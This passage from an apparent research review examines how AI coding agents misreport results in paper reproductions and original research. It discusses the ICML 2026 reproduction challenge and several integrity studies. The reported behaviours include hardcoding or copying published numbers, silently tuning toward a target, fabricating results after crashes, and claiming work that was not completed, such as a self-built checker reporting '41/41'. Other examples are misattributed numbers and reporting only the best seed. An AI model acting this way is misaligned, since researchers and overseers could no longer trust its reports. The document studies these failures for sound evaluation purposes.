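| CORE-Bench, hardest level | 20 of 45 tasks (44%) | Tasks with a shortcut available | How often agents took it |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 5 of 56 failures (9%) | Failures after falling back on an image or the web | Fallbacks that earned the point |
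| Kohler and colleagues' test | 42 of 335 runs (12.5%) | Runs not rated clean for hardcoding | How many numbers in each run |
| PaperBench | 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) | Runs that used a blocked website | Copying from anywhere else |

The published counts in the third row are of flagged runs, so they are compatible with very different shares of hardcoded values. The average paper in that test has about 300 table cells. If every flagged run contained a single hardcoded value, roughly one number in 2,000 would be hardcoded. If every value in those runs were hardcoded, the share would be about one in eight.

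The counts in these rows don't separate cases the agent disclosed from cases it didn't. A hardcoded placeholder that the agent mentions in its report misleads nobody, so the counts don't measure how often agents are dishonest.

### What the final code doesn't show

Suppose again that an agent's classifier reaches 76.1% and the paper reports 79.4%. The agent may leave its code alone and type 79.4% into the report, so an auditor who searches the code for suspicious constants will find none. Running the code would expose the mismatch. If the agent got the number from a web search or a file, the log would show that too, but a number the model remembered from training leaves no such trace. RECLAIM catches copied numbers by requiring each reported number to be traceable to a run.

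Hardcoded values are the easiest of the three to find in the final code, if the auditor has all of it. But an invented result can be hard to tell from a legitimate constant, such as a cut-off that the paper specifies.

Silent tuning leaves the least evidence, because the final code does compute the reported number and only a record of earlier attempts would show the tuning. Neither of the 2026 audits was designed to measure it. CORE-Bench supplies finished code, which leaves little to tune, and Kohler and colleagues hid the number that an agent would have tuned towards.

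An agent that can see the target result can often try different settings until it matches, because papers leave many details out. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, compared 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics with the papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing settings such as learning rates made up 26.2% of the gaps.

One of Kohler and colleagues' papers has such a gap. Its data identify political parties by number, but the paper doesn't say which number means Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, which was correct, and got a B. An agent with the published table could have tried both and kept the one that matched. That would have given the right answer, but the final script would contain only 200, with no sign that the agent had tried 100. The script would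 also show no sign of a search through less defensible choices.

An agent that repeats a task can end up with several results to choose from, even without deliberately searching for them. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same tasks three times, coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs.

Liu and colleagues propose a new format for publishing research that addresses both copying and lost attempts. It stores a paper's reasoning, code, experiment history and results separately, so an agent checking the work can receive the code without the results. They argue that this prevents agents from fabricating results by copying the expected values. An agent could still make up a value, as the hardcoding audit suggests, but that value is unlikely to match a result the agent hasn't seen. In tests based on PaperBench and RE-Bench,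 a set of AI research tasks, agents using the format succeeded in 64.4% of reproductions, compared with 57.4% for agents using ordinary papers and code. These success rates don't measure whether agents reported their results honestly.

The history of experiments would help an auditor more with tuning, because it includes failed attempts, with what the researcher tried and why it didn't work. For new research, a language model compiles this history from the conversation between the researcher and the agent. An auditor could use it to count the settings an agent tried before it reached 79.4%, but only if the history is complete. The auditor couldn't tell from the history alone whether the model had left out a failed attempt, so they would still need the original logs.

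## Large-scale use: the ICML 2026 reproductions and work beside human researchers

Over 19 days from 15 July 2026, volunteers used coding agents to check more than two thousand machine learning papers accepted to that year's ICML, and published what the agents found. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, organised the challenge. Unlike a benchmark, the challenge had no answer key, so an agent whose result differed from the published one had to decide what the difference meant.

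The totals come from Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a post on Hugging Face's blog:

| What the organisers counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,221 |
| Logbooks (public records of an attempt) | 6,816 |
| Papers examined | 2,226 |
| Papers with at least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced papers | 266 (12%) |
| Papers with at least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
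| Papers on which independent teams got conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

One paper can appear in several rows. An automated judge gave the verdicts, which depend heavily on what participants chose to test and how the judge graded it.

### What agents had to record

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs each agent to keep a logbook with a page for every major claim in the paper. The agent runs its experiments through a tool that saves the exact command, script, output and running time. It also publishes its data and intermediate files, and writes a summary comparing the scale and cost of its attempt with those of a full replication.

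The agent must attempt a paper even if its authors released no code. It may use a small or artificial setup only when the real one is unavailable or infeasible. It must then label the test "toy", state what prevented a full test, and not present the result as a full reproduction. An agent that trained the invented image classifier on a tenth of the data and got 76.1% would have to disclose the reduction.

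The guide is less helpful about contradictions. Its only sample finding is a match (a score of 0.841 against a published 0.843), and it doesn't explain what evidence an agent needs before calling a claim false.

The tool also records only the runs that the agent passes through it. An agent could try twenty learning rates elsewhere and log only the one that gave 79.4%. A full trace of the session would expose this, but Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) required public traces only for two special awards and left them optional for the leaderboard.

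### Two points for either verdict

A well-supported falsification earned as many leaderboard points as a confirmation. The evidence is a reply to a post by ProCreations, the participant in second place, in which an unnamed user rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files. Verified and falsified claims earned 2 points each, toy results 1 and inconclusive results 0. The top two totals fit these values exactly:

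| Participant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

When refuting a claim earns the same reward as confirming it, an agent with good evidence against the claim gains nothing by changing a mismatch into a match. PaperBench, CORE-Bench and MLE-bench don't reward refutations this way.

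But if the agent gets 76.1% and can't tell whether the mismatch is its own fault, the honest verdict is "inconclusive", which earns nothing. The agent can instead earn 2 points, if the judge accepts its verdict, by declaring the claim false or by tuning the classifier until the claim looks true. The scoring therefore doesn't favor agreement with the paper, but it still rewards claiming more certainty than the evidence supports. Agents also have an incentive to omit the toy label, because doing so may earn 2 points instead of 1, and they lose nothing if the judge merely restores it.

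Participants may not have known that the two verdicts were rewarded equally. Hugging Face's opening announcement, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), said that verified claims would appear on the leaderboard and that anyone with a verified logbook would get a certificate. The prizes, all in computing credit, were $2,000 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for the best falsification or negative result, and $500 for the best reproduction with a human involved. The organisers read the contenders' logbooks themselves before confirming the winners, but they didn't read thousands of others.

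### When two teams disagree

The judge was GLM-5.2, a language model. According to the reply to ProCreations, it graded each logbook on the evidence inside it. An agent therefore could not earn points just by stating a verdict, but the judge's decision still depended on which tests the agent chose to run. For 405 claims in 240 papers, the judge accepted a confirmation from one participant and a falsification from another.

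One of these claims is a mathematical result about a training process, which the paper states for values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 at 60 network sizes. The result failed every time, and the judge marked the claim falsified. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three network sizes, and the result held. That participant also saw it fail at 0.66 but attributed the failure to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim verified.

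The second participant flagged the mismatch but attributed it to slow convergence without testing that explanation. If the endpoint test is right, this was a mistake. A longer run at 0.66 would have shown whether slow convergence was the cause. The judge could have asked for one but accepted the explanation along with the successful runs.

Such conflicts were common. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified, 142 also had a "verified" verdict from someone else. A reader who sees only one of the two logbooks therefore can't rely on its verdict. The 142 falsifications weren't necessarily wrong, since the endpoint test was the stronger experiment.

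People later reviewed some of the claimed falsifications, and Abid reports that some were wrong while others exposed real errors. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the theory and the code. In another case, filler tokens, added to make inputs equally long, had distorted an evaluation. The organisers also contacted authors, some of whom confirmed the findings and began corrections.

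Another confirmed problem was counterexamples that appear only after a long run. An agent that stops early sees the claim hold and confirms it, so a short test can wrongly verify a claim as well as wrongly falsify one.

The 23% figure is based on the automated judge's verdicts, not on confirmed errors. Hugging Face froze the verdicts when the challenge ended, so the figure presumably still includes falsifications that reviewers later rejected. If "contested" covers the 242 papers with conflicting results, those papers make up nearly half of the 23%.

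### What the 51% and the 23% depend on

Participants chose their own papers and earned points for each claim, which gave them an incentive to pick claims that took little work to test. The top two, ai-sherpa and ProCreations, each published about 19 logbooks a day and together produced a tenth of the total. The judge verified 91% of ai-sherpa's claims and 83% of ProCreations', but half of all the papers examined had no verified claims. The top two may have been more skilled, or they may have picked papers whose claims were easier to settle.

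Some claims can be checked without an experiment. In *Falsification logbook*, also from the second-placed participant, the agent declared six claims false in a few seconds, using only arithmetic on the original paper's tables. One claim was that scores on a reasoning test fall by 45% as the problems become more complex, but the paper's figures give a fall of 35%. Catching such errors is useful, but it doesn't show whether rerunning the language models would give the scores in the table. If the judge accepted all six findings, they earned as much as six expensive training runs.

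The same participant's *Reproduction logbook* makes more informative use of published figures. The paper claims that rewarding a model for its reasoning steps, rather than only for correct answers, both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. The released table supports the first half of this claim, with the shortcut rate falling from 0.460 to 0.380 or 0.250. But on the same hard problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts also fell, from 0.428 to 0.031 or 0.007. The logbook marks this claim falsified and the other five verified.

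At the other extreme, some tests have almost no connection to the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper on how models learn to deceive during training and how to detect it. The logbook describes giving five mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved two, and comparing the lengths of its right and wrong answers. JIghomena expected a toy point for each of two claims. In a second logbook, also called *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the same participant defends a generic test of repeated sampling as a "faithful API-accessible proxy" because most of the conference's language model papers claim some improvement in accuracy or reasoning. Both tests are labelled "toy", as required, but that word suggests a smaller version of the paper's experiment, and the five mathematics problems replace the experiment with an unrelated test.

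Cost explains many of the small tests. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants, or $15,000 in all. That is less than $7 for each of the 2,226 papers, although participants could also spend their own money. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the conference's top papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. When a result fails to replicate on a thousandth of the original budget, the test may only have needed more computing.

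The phrase "at least one" also inflates the 23%. Suppose that 2% of the verdicts on true claims wrongly come out as "falsified", and that these errors are independent. A paper whose claims are all true then has a probability of

1 − 0.98^*n*

of getting at least one false falsification from *n* verdicts. For one logbook with five claims, this is 10%. The average paper in the challenge had about three logbooks, and 15 verdicts give 26%, which is already more than the 23% that the organisers reported. Real errors cluster on difficult papers, and some papers had many more logbooks than others, so the true effect is probably smaller. Because some of the falsifications were genuine, the 23% can't all be error either. But the calculation shows why the share of papers with a falsified claim would rise as more people joined, even if the papers stayed the same.

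### Audits of papers that nobody chose

SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, avoided self-selection by having its agents audit all 168 papers chosen for talks at the same conference. According to 机器之心, SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them, and more than 80% in 8. The 168 papers were the top 0.7% of submissions, so the results may not apply to the rest of the conference.

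*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程浅, 2026) gives the same 34 and 8, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. It describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce, which overstates SAI's finding that its agents reproduced no more than 40% of the claims in those papers. PaperRepro's false verdicts came from the same mistake of treating a failed run as a finding about the paper. Some of SAI's failures had causes that have little bearing on whether the result is true, such as missing files, broken software packages and, for four papers, models that are no longer online. 程浅 does warn that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud.

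In one of the more serious cases, a paper promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%. The agent found this by comparing the paper's statement with a file, without needing to match a score, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

Checks of this kind can be quite accurate. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, and used a second pass to try to refute its findings. The system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged two to be incorrect (1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5.9%). They rejected 10% in total, including findings they judged trivial.

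The 23% figure lacks a human check of a sample. The low error rate of 1.7% doesn't apply to the challenge, because a missing script or a mismatch between code and text is easier to confirm than a failed experiment. It also doesn't show how many discrepancies the system missed, because the reviewers looked only at those it had reported.

### Agents working with a researcher

In everyday research, the person who asked for a reproduction can often question the result directly. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, documented by OpenAI and academic partners, in which research groups used agents to repair or rewrite scientific programs. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and the researchers shifted much of their effort to checking it. One group rebuilt a program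 that locates fragments of genetic code in a genome. The old and new versions agreed on more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast fragments. This check was straightforward because the group could use the old program's output as a target result.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to measure the effect of an agent. They chose one published result from each of ten award-winning machine learning papers and ten social science papers. Five evaluators made 50 attempts of up to three hours each, 25 with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) and 25 without generative AI.

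Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with one. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true difference may be larger, since five sessions without an agent hit the time limit and no session with an agent did. The evaluators were co-authors of the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have influenced how they worked.

The prompt required the agent to reproduce the result by running the paper's code and to report the exact value without rounding. The agent could change settings and software versions but not the scientific logic. If it failed two or three times on the same error, it had to stop and ask the human.

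In 19 of the 25 sessions, the agent did all the work after the evaluator started the session. In the other six, people stepped in mainly during setup, code execution, comparison of results and investigation of discrepancies. One agent made a major error and needed redirection. Another spent a long time on the wrong approach, then stopped as instructed and proposed a different one. The evaluator approved the new approach, and it worked.

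Most obstacles arose before there were any results to compare. A review of the logs, done with an agent's help, found 122 obstacles in the 25 sessions, of which 74 were during setup, 40 while running the code, and only 8 while extracting or reporting results. The study therefore provides much more evidence about repairing software than about handling mismatches between reproduced and published results. Agents were good at repair, and on four papers they fully resolved missing or broken files that people working alone could not.

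Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two social science papers that the Institute for Replication, which re-examines published studies, had judged not to reproduce perfectly. The evaluators didn't know how any of the papers had fared. At least one attempt matched the target number for each of the ten social science papers, including these two. But each attempt aimed to reproduce only one number, and the known fault may have affected a different one. A paper also counted as matched if any attempt succeeded, even one made without an agent. The two papers therefore don't show how an agent reports a result that is known to be wrong.

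For one machine learning paper, the target was a Basque language model's score of 30.26 on questions from official Basque proficiency exams, and every attempt that produced a result fell outside the tolerance. For another paper, on defences against adversarial attacks, no attempt produced a usable result.

The prompt's rule for what counted as a match is flawed. A result matched if it agreed with the paper to every decimal place the paper prints. Otherwise, the agent had to run the code twice more and check whether "the reproduction value" fell inside the 95% prediction interval computed from the agent's own runs. Taken literally, this check can't fail, because with three runs the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean, and no run can lie more than about 1.15 standard deviations from it. An agent that followed the wording exactly could declare 76.1% a match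 with 79.4%. The researchers presumably meant to check whether the paper's value falls inside the interval, and the recorded mismatch on the Basque model suggests at least some evaluators or agents read it that way.

Nadgir and colleagues had only the numbers in the papers to compare with, not verified answers. They state that they therefore couldn't assess whether the outcomes were correct, so the halved time shows only that sessions ended sooner.

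## How agents report unwelcome results when there is no published number to match

An agent doing original research can also get an unwelcome result. Suppose it designs its own image classifier to beat a standard one that scores 79.4%, but the new one reaches only 76.1%. Nobody has published what the new classifier should score, so the agent has no answer to copy. It could still invent a better figure, report only its best run or describe tests it never ran. In one large test of original research, most agent-written papers failed an integrity check, but in a much smaller study, researchers found no misrepresented results in the finished papers.

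### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use, and could delegate work to subagents (separate instances of the model that report back). The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

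They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the research was weak. When Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code, they found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more compelling conclusion. Both agents started with marketable claims and dropped them for negative results. The personality agent had planned to report that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but dropped the claim when an early test found no effect. The detector agent had already settled on a negative result when a test on a second model seemed to reverse it. The reversal would have given it a positive finding to publish, but it checked the statistics and found an error.

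The subagents were less reliable. The log review found five cases in which a subagent had hallucinated or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before they reached the final drafts. So the same model did misreport results, and the papers were free of these errors at least partly because the work was checked.

Before the runs, seven of 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick its results, and four expected it to misreport or lie about an experiment's success. The log review confirmed neither expectation, though one of the human graders wrote that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". The detector paper also overstated a negative result. After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no signal from inside the model would help, which another grader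 called "a huge leap". Balani and Panda's model similarly concluded too much from a study that was too small.

A negative result was also a convenient way to finish. The agents had to submit a paper, and their automated reviewer rejected every draft, so they narrowed their claims and added caveats. An agent that chooses its own claim can write a paper about why a method failed, which isn't possible when a benchmark sets the target.

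Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and that agent also reported a negative finding. But three papers are too few to estimate how often agents misreport results. If agents did so in half of all such projects, all three papers would still be honest one time in eight. The study does show that an agent can work for days with little supervision and still report that its idea failed.

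### The integrity check that 114 papers failed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, most of them from US national laboratories. For each paper, a scientist who had worked on it proposed an unpublished research direction and set the conditions for success. The agents also received rules of conduct, including one that every number in their papers must trace to a log entry. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each agent's paper with its code and logs.

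Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, many of them for several reasons:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
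| Hardcoded results appear as computed ones | 2 |

The check is strict because a submission fails if it misses any one of about 18 criteria. GPT-6 Astra, also one of the nine agents, met 98% of the criteria and still failed on four of its 15 papers. The weakest six agents failed on all 90 of their papers, but strictness doesn't explain their results, because they met only 54% to 67% of the criteria.

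A false claim of completed work can start as a programming mistake. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5, omitted four of its planned experiments from the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker showed "41/41" runs complete. The agent relied on that result in its later reviews.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the logs and found 34 in which an agent noticed that it had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the baseline on the full dataset and on three further materials, and made those results the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues list this as a weakness because the agent stopped pursuing the objective, but a reader who wants to know whether the method works would see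 it as openly reporting a problem.

The pass rate depends on the judge. When another team regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with 6 under GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had the lowest failure rates under both judges, so that ranking isn't due only to an OpenAI model favouring its own company's agents.

### A real number from the wrong experiment

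*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the regrading study, also investigated where the unsupported numbers came from. Suppose an agent's paper reports a score of 79.4% for its new classifier. If no run produced that figure, the agent invented it. If the standard classifier scored 79.4%, the agent misattributed a real number by putting it in the wrong row. The result is false either way, but searching the agent's files for "79.4" would find the misattributed number and seem to confirm it. Filling in tables automatically from result files prevents many misattributions, but it won't stop an agent that writes invented values into the files.

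To trace numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that works in three steps. It takes each number from the paper and looks for the same value, after rounding, in the files of results that the agent's code produced. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to the value in the file. If the passage has *c* distinct content words, *k* of which also appear in the labels, and the two together contain *u* distinct words, the score is

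*k* / √(*u* · *c*)

An eight-word passage that shares four words with a six-word label scores 4 / √(10 × 8) = 0.45, well above the required 0.12. Finally, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby wrong values. For 79.4, the decoys would run from 78.4 to 80.4 in steps of 0.2, skipping 79.4. The program certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

The main rates come from people, not from the program. An annotator examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions, with the program's best three matches for each but not its verdict, and a second annotator independently labelled 48 of them. Forty-five turned out to be settings or other non-results. The other 211 break down as follows:

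| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| Found only for a different experiment, run or measure | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

The sample overrepresents certified numbers. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers have a wrong source. In some cases the agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's result as the new method's. They conclude that unsupported numbers are typically misattributed rather than invented.

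The study's own decoys weaken that conclusion, because the files contain so many numbers that about 87% of the decoys matched something by chance, or 72% if the search skipped bulk data such as long lists of raw values. An invented number would often match something too, and the annotator would then label it as having a wrong source. If all 53 unsupported numbers were invented and matched as often as the decoys, between 38 and 46 of them would get that label, not far below the 47 observed. For instance, one reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Cases where the number's label in the file nearly fits the claim are better evidence of misattribution, but the study doesn't count them separately.

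A misattributed number can also come from selecting results. Some papers gave the result of a single seed as the average over several, which would be selective reporting if the agent picked its best seed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how often the wrong number was the more flattering one, which would help separate carelessness from selection. They do cite InnovationEval (2026), a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

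The program is most useful for confirming numbers. Of the 85 it certified in the labelled sample, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, so most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are still sound. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 with a wrong source. An LLM judge that checks only a few headline figures may therefore miss many misattributions.

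### Fabricated results in 2025

An older estimate that still circulates, that agents fabricate results about 80% of the time, comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 201 open-ended tasks based on machine learning workshops, and Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran experiments for ten of them. According to the LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight of the ten reports relied on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real results. With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%.

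Chen and colleagues traced the problem to failed code. When an experiment crashed, the agent often made up plausible-looking results instead of reporting the crash, even when it was instructed not to fabricate. Human reviewers noticed some of the fabrications because the numbers were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored near 0.5. The 80% describes an agent from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A related problem persists in newer models, for which *Into the Unknown* reports 68 false claims of completed work.

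### Why these studies can't isolate the effect of a target

Misreports don't require a published answer, since agents produced many without one. But these studies can't tell us whether having a target result makes misreports more or less common, because they differ in too many other ways:

| Study | Models | Published numbers available | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
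| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Related work | Misrepresenting work to support a stronger conclusion | None found in 3 papers |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine agents from 2026 | Related work, plus the original paper, code and data | Breaking any integrity criterion | 114 of 135 papers |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Related work | Synthetic or placeholder results | 8 of 10 tasks |

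The choice of model doesn't explain the gap between the top two rows. Opus 4.8 wrote both of the original papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, yet all 15 of its papers failed Lee and colleagues' check. Differences in definition probably explain part of the gap. One typical failure in *Into the Unknown* was a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Kirgis and colleagues might not have counted this as misrepresentation, because it doesn't obviously make the conclusion more compelling. Their instruction to double-check subagents may also explain some of the gap.

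*Into the Unknown* is also an imperfect test of research without a target, because the agents had the original paper's results, which they could copy as a baseline, and often a threshold to reach. One task, for example, counted a new method as a substantial advance if it matched the old one's accuracy with at most half the training data. An agent can tune towards that threshold much as it can towards a published result of 79.4%.

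The closest controlled evidence remains Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment with the paper's PDF, which tested missing data rather than a mismatch.

### An experiment that could

To isolate the effect of the published number, researchers could vary only that number and keep the agent, instructions and other materials the same. They would start with a classifier whose accuracy they had already measured at about 76.1%, along with how much it varies between seeds. They would then randomly assign each run one of three versions of the paper. One version would report 79.4% accuracy, another would report 72.8%, and the third would omit the figure. The researchers would have to change or remove the figure everywhere it appears, including in the plots, and block web access so the agent couldn't look up the original.

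The two false targets lie equally far above and below the true result, so they distinguish two kinds of bias. An agent that adjusts its result to match the paper would report more than 76.1% with the high target and less with the low one, while an agent that prefers impressive numbers would report too high a result in all three versions.

The researchers would also need a log of every run the agent made, including those it left out of its report. A grader who didn't know which version the agent had received would check whether each number came from the right run and whether the report disclosed any search for a better result. In the two versions with a target, a separate grader would record whether the agent flagged the mismatch. Researchers could measure how much a checking agent reduces misreports by adding one to a random half of the trials. If the misreport rate were 10% without a target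 and 20% with one, they would need about 200 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of the trials used the same few papers.
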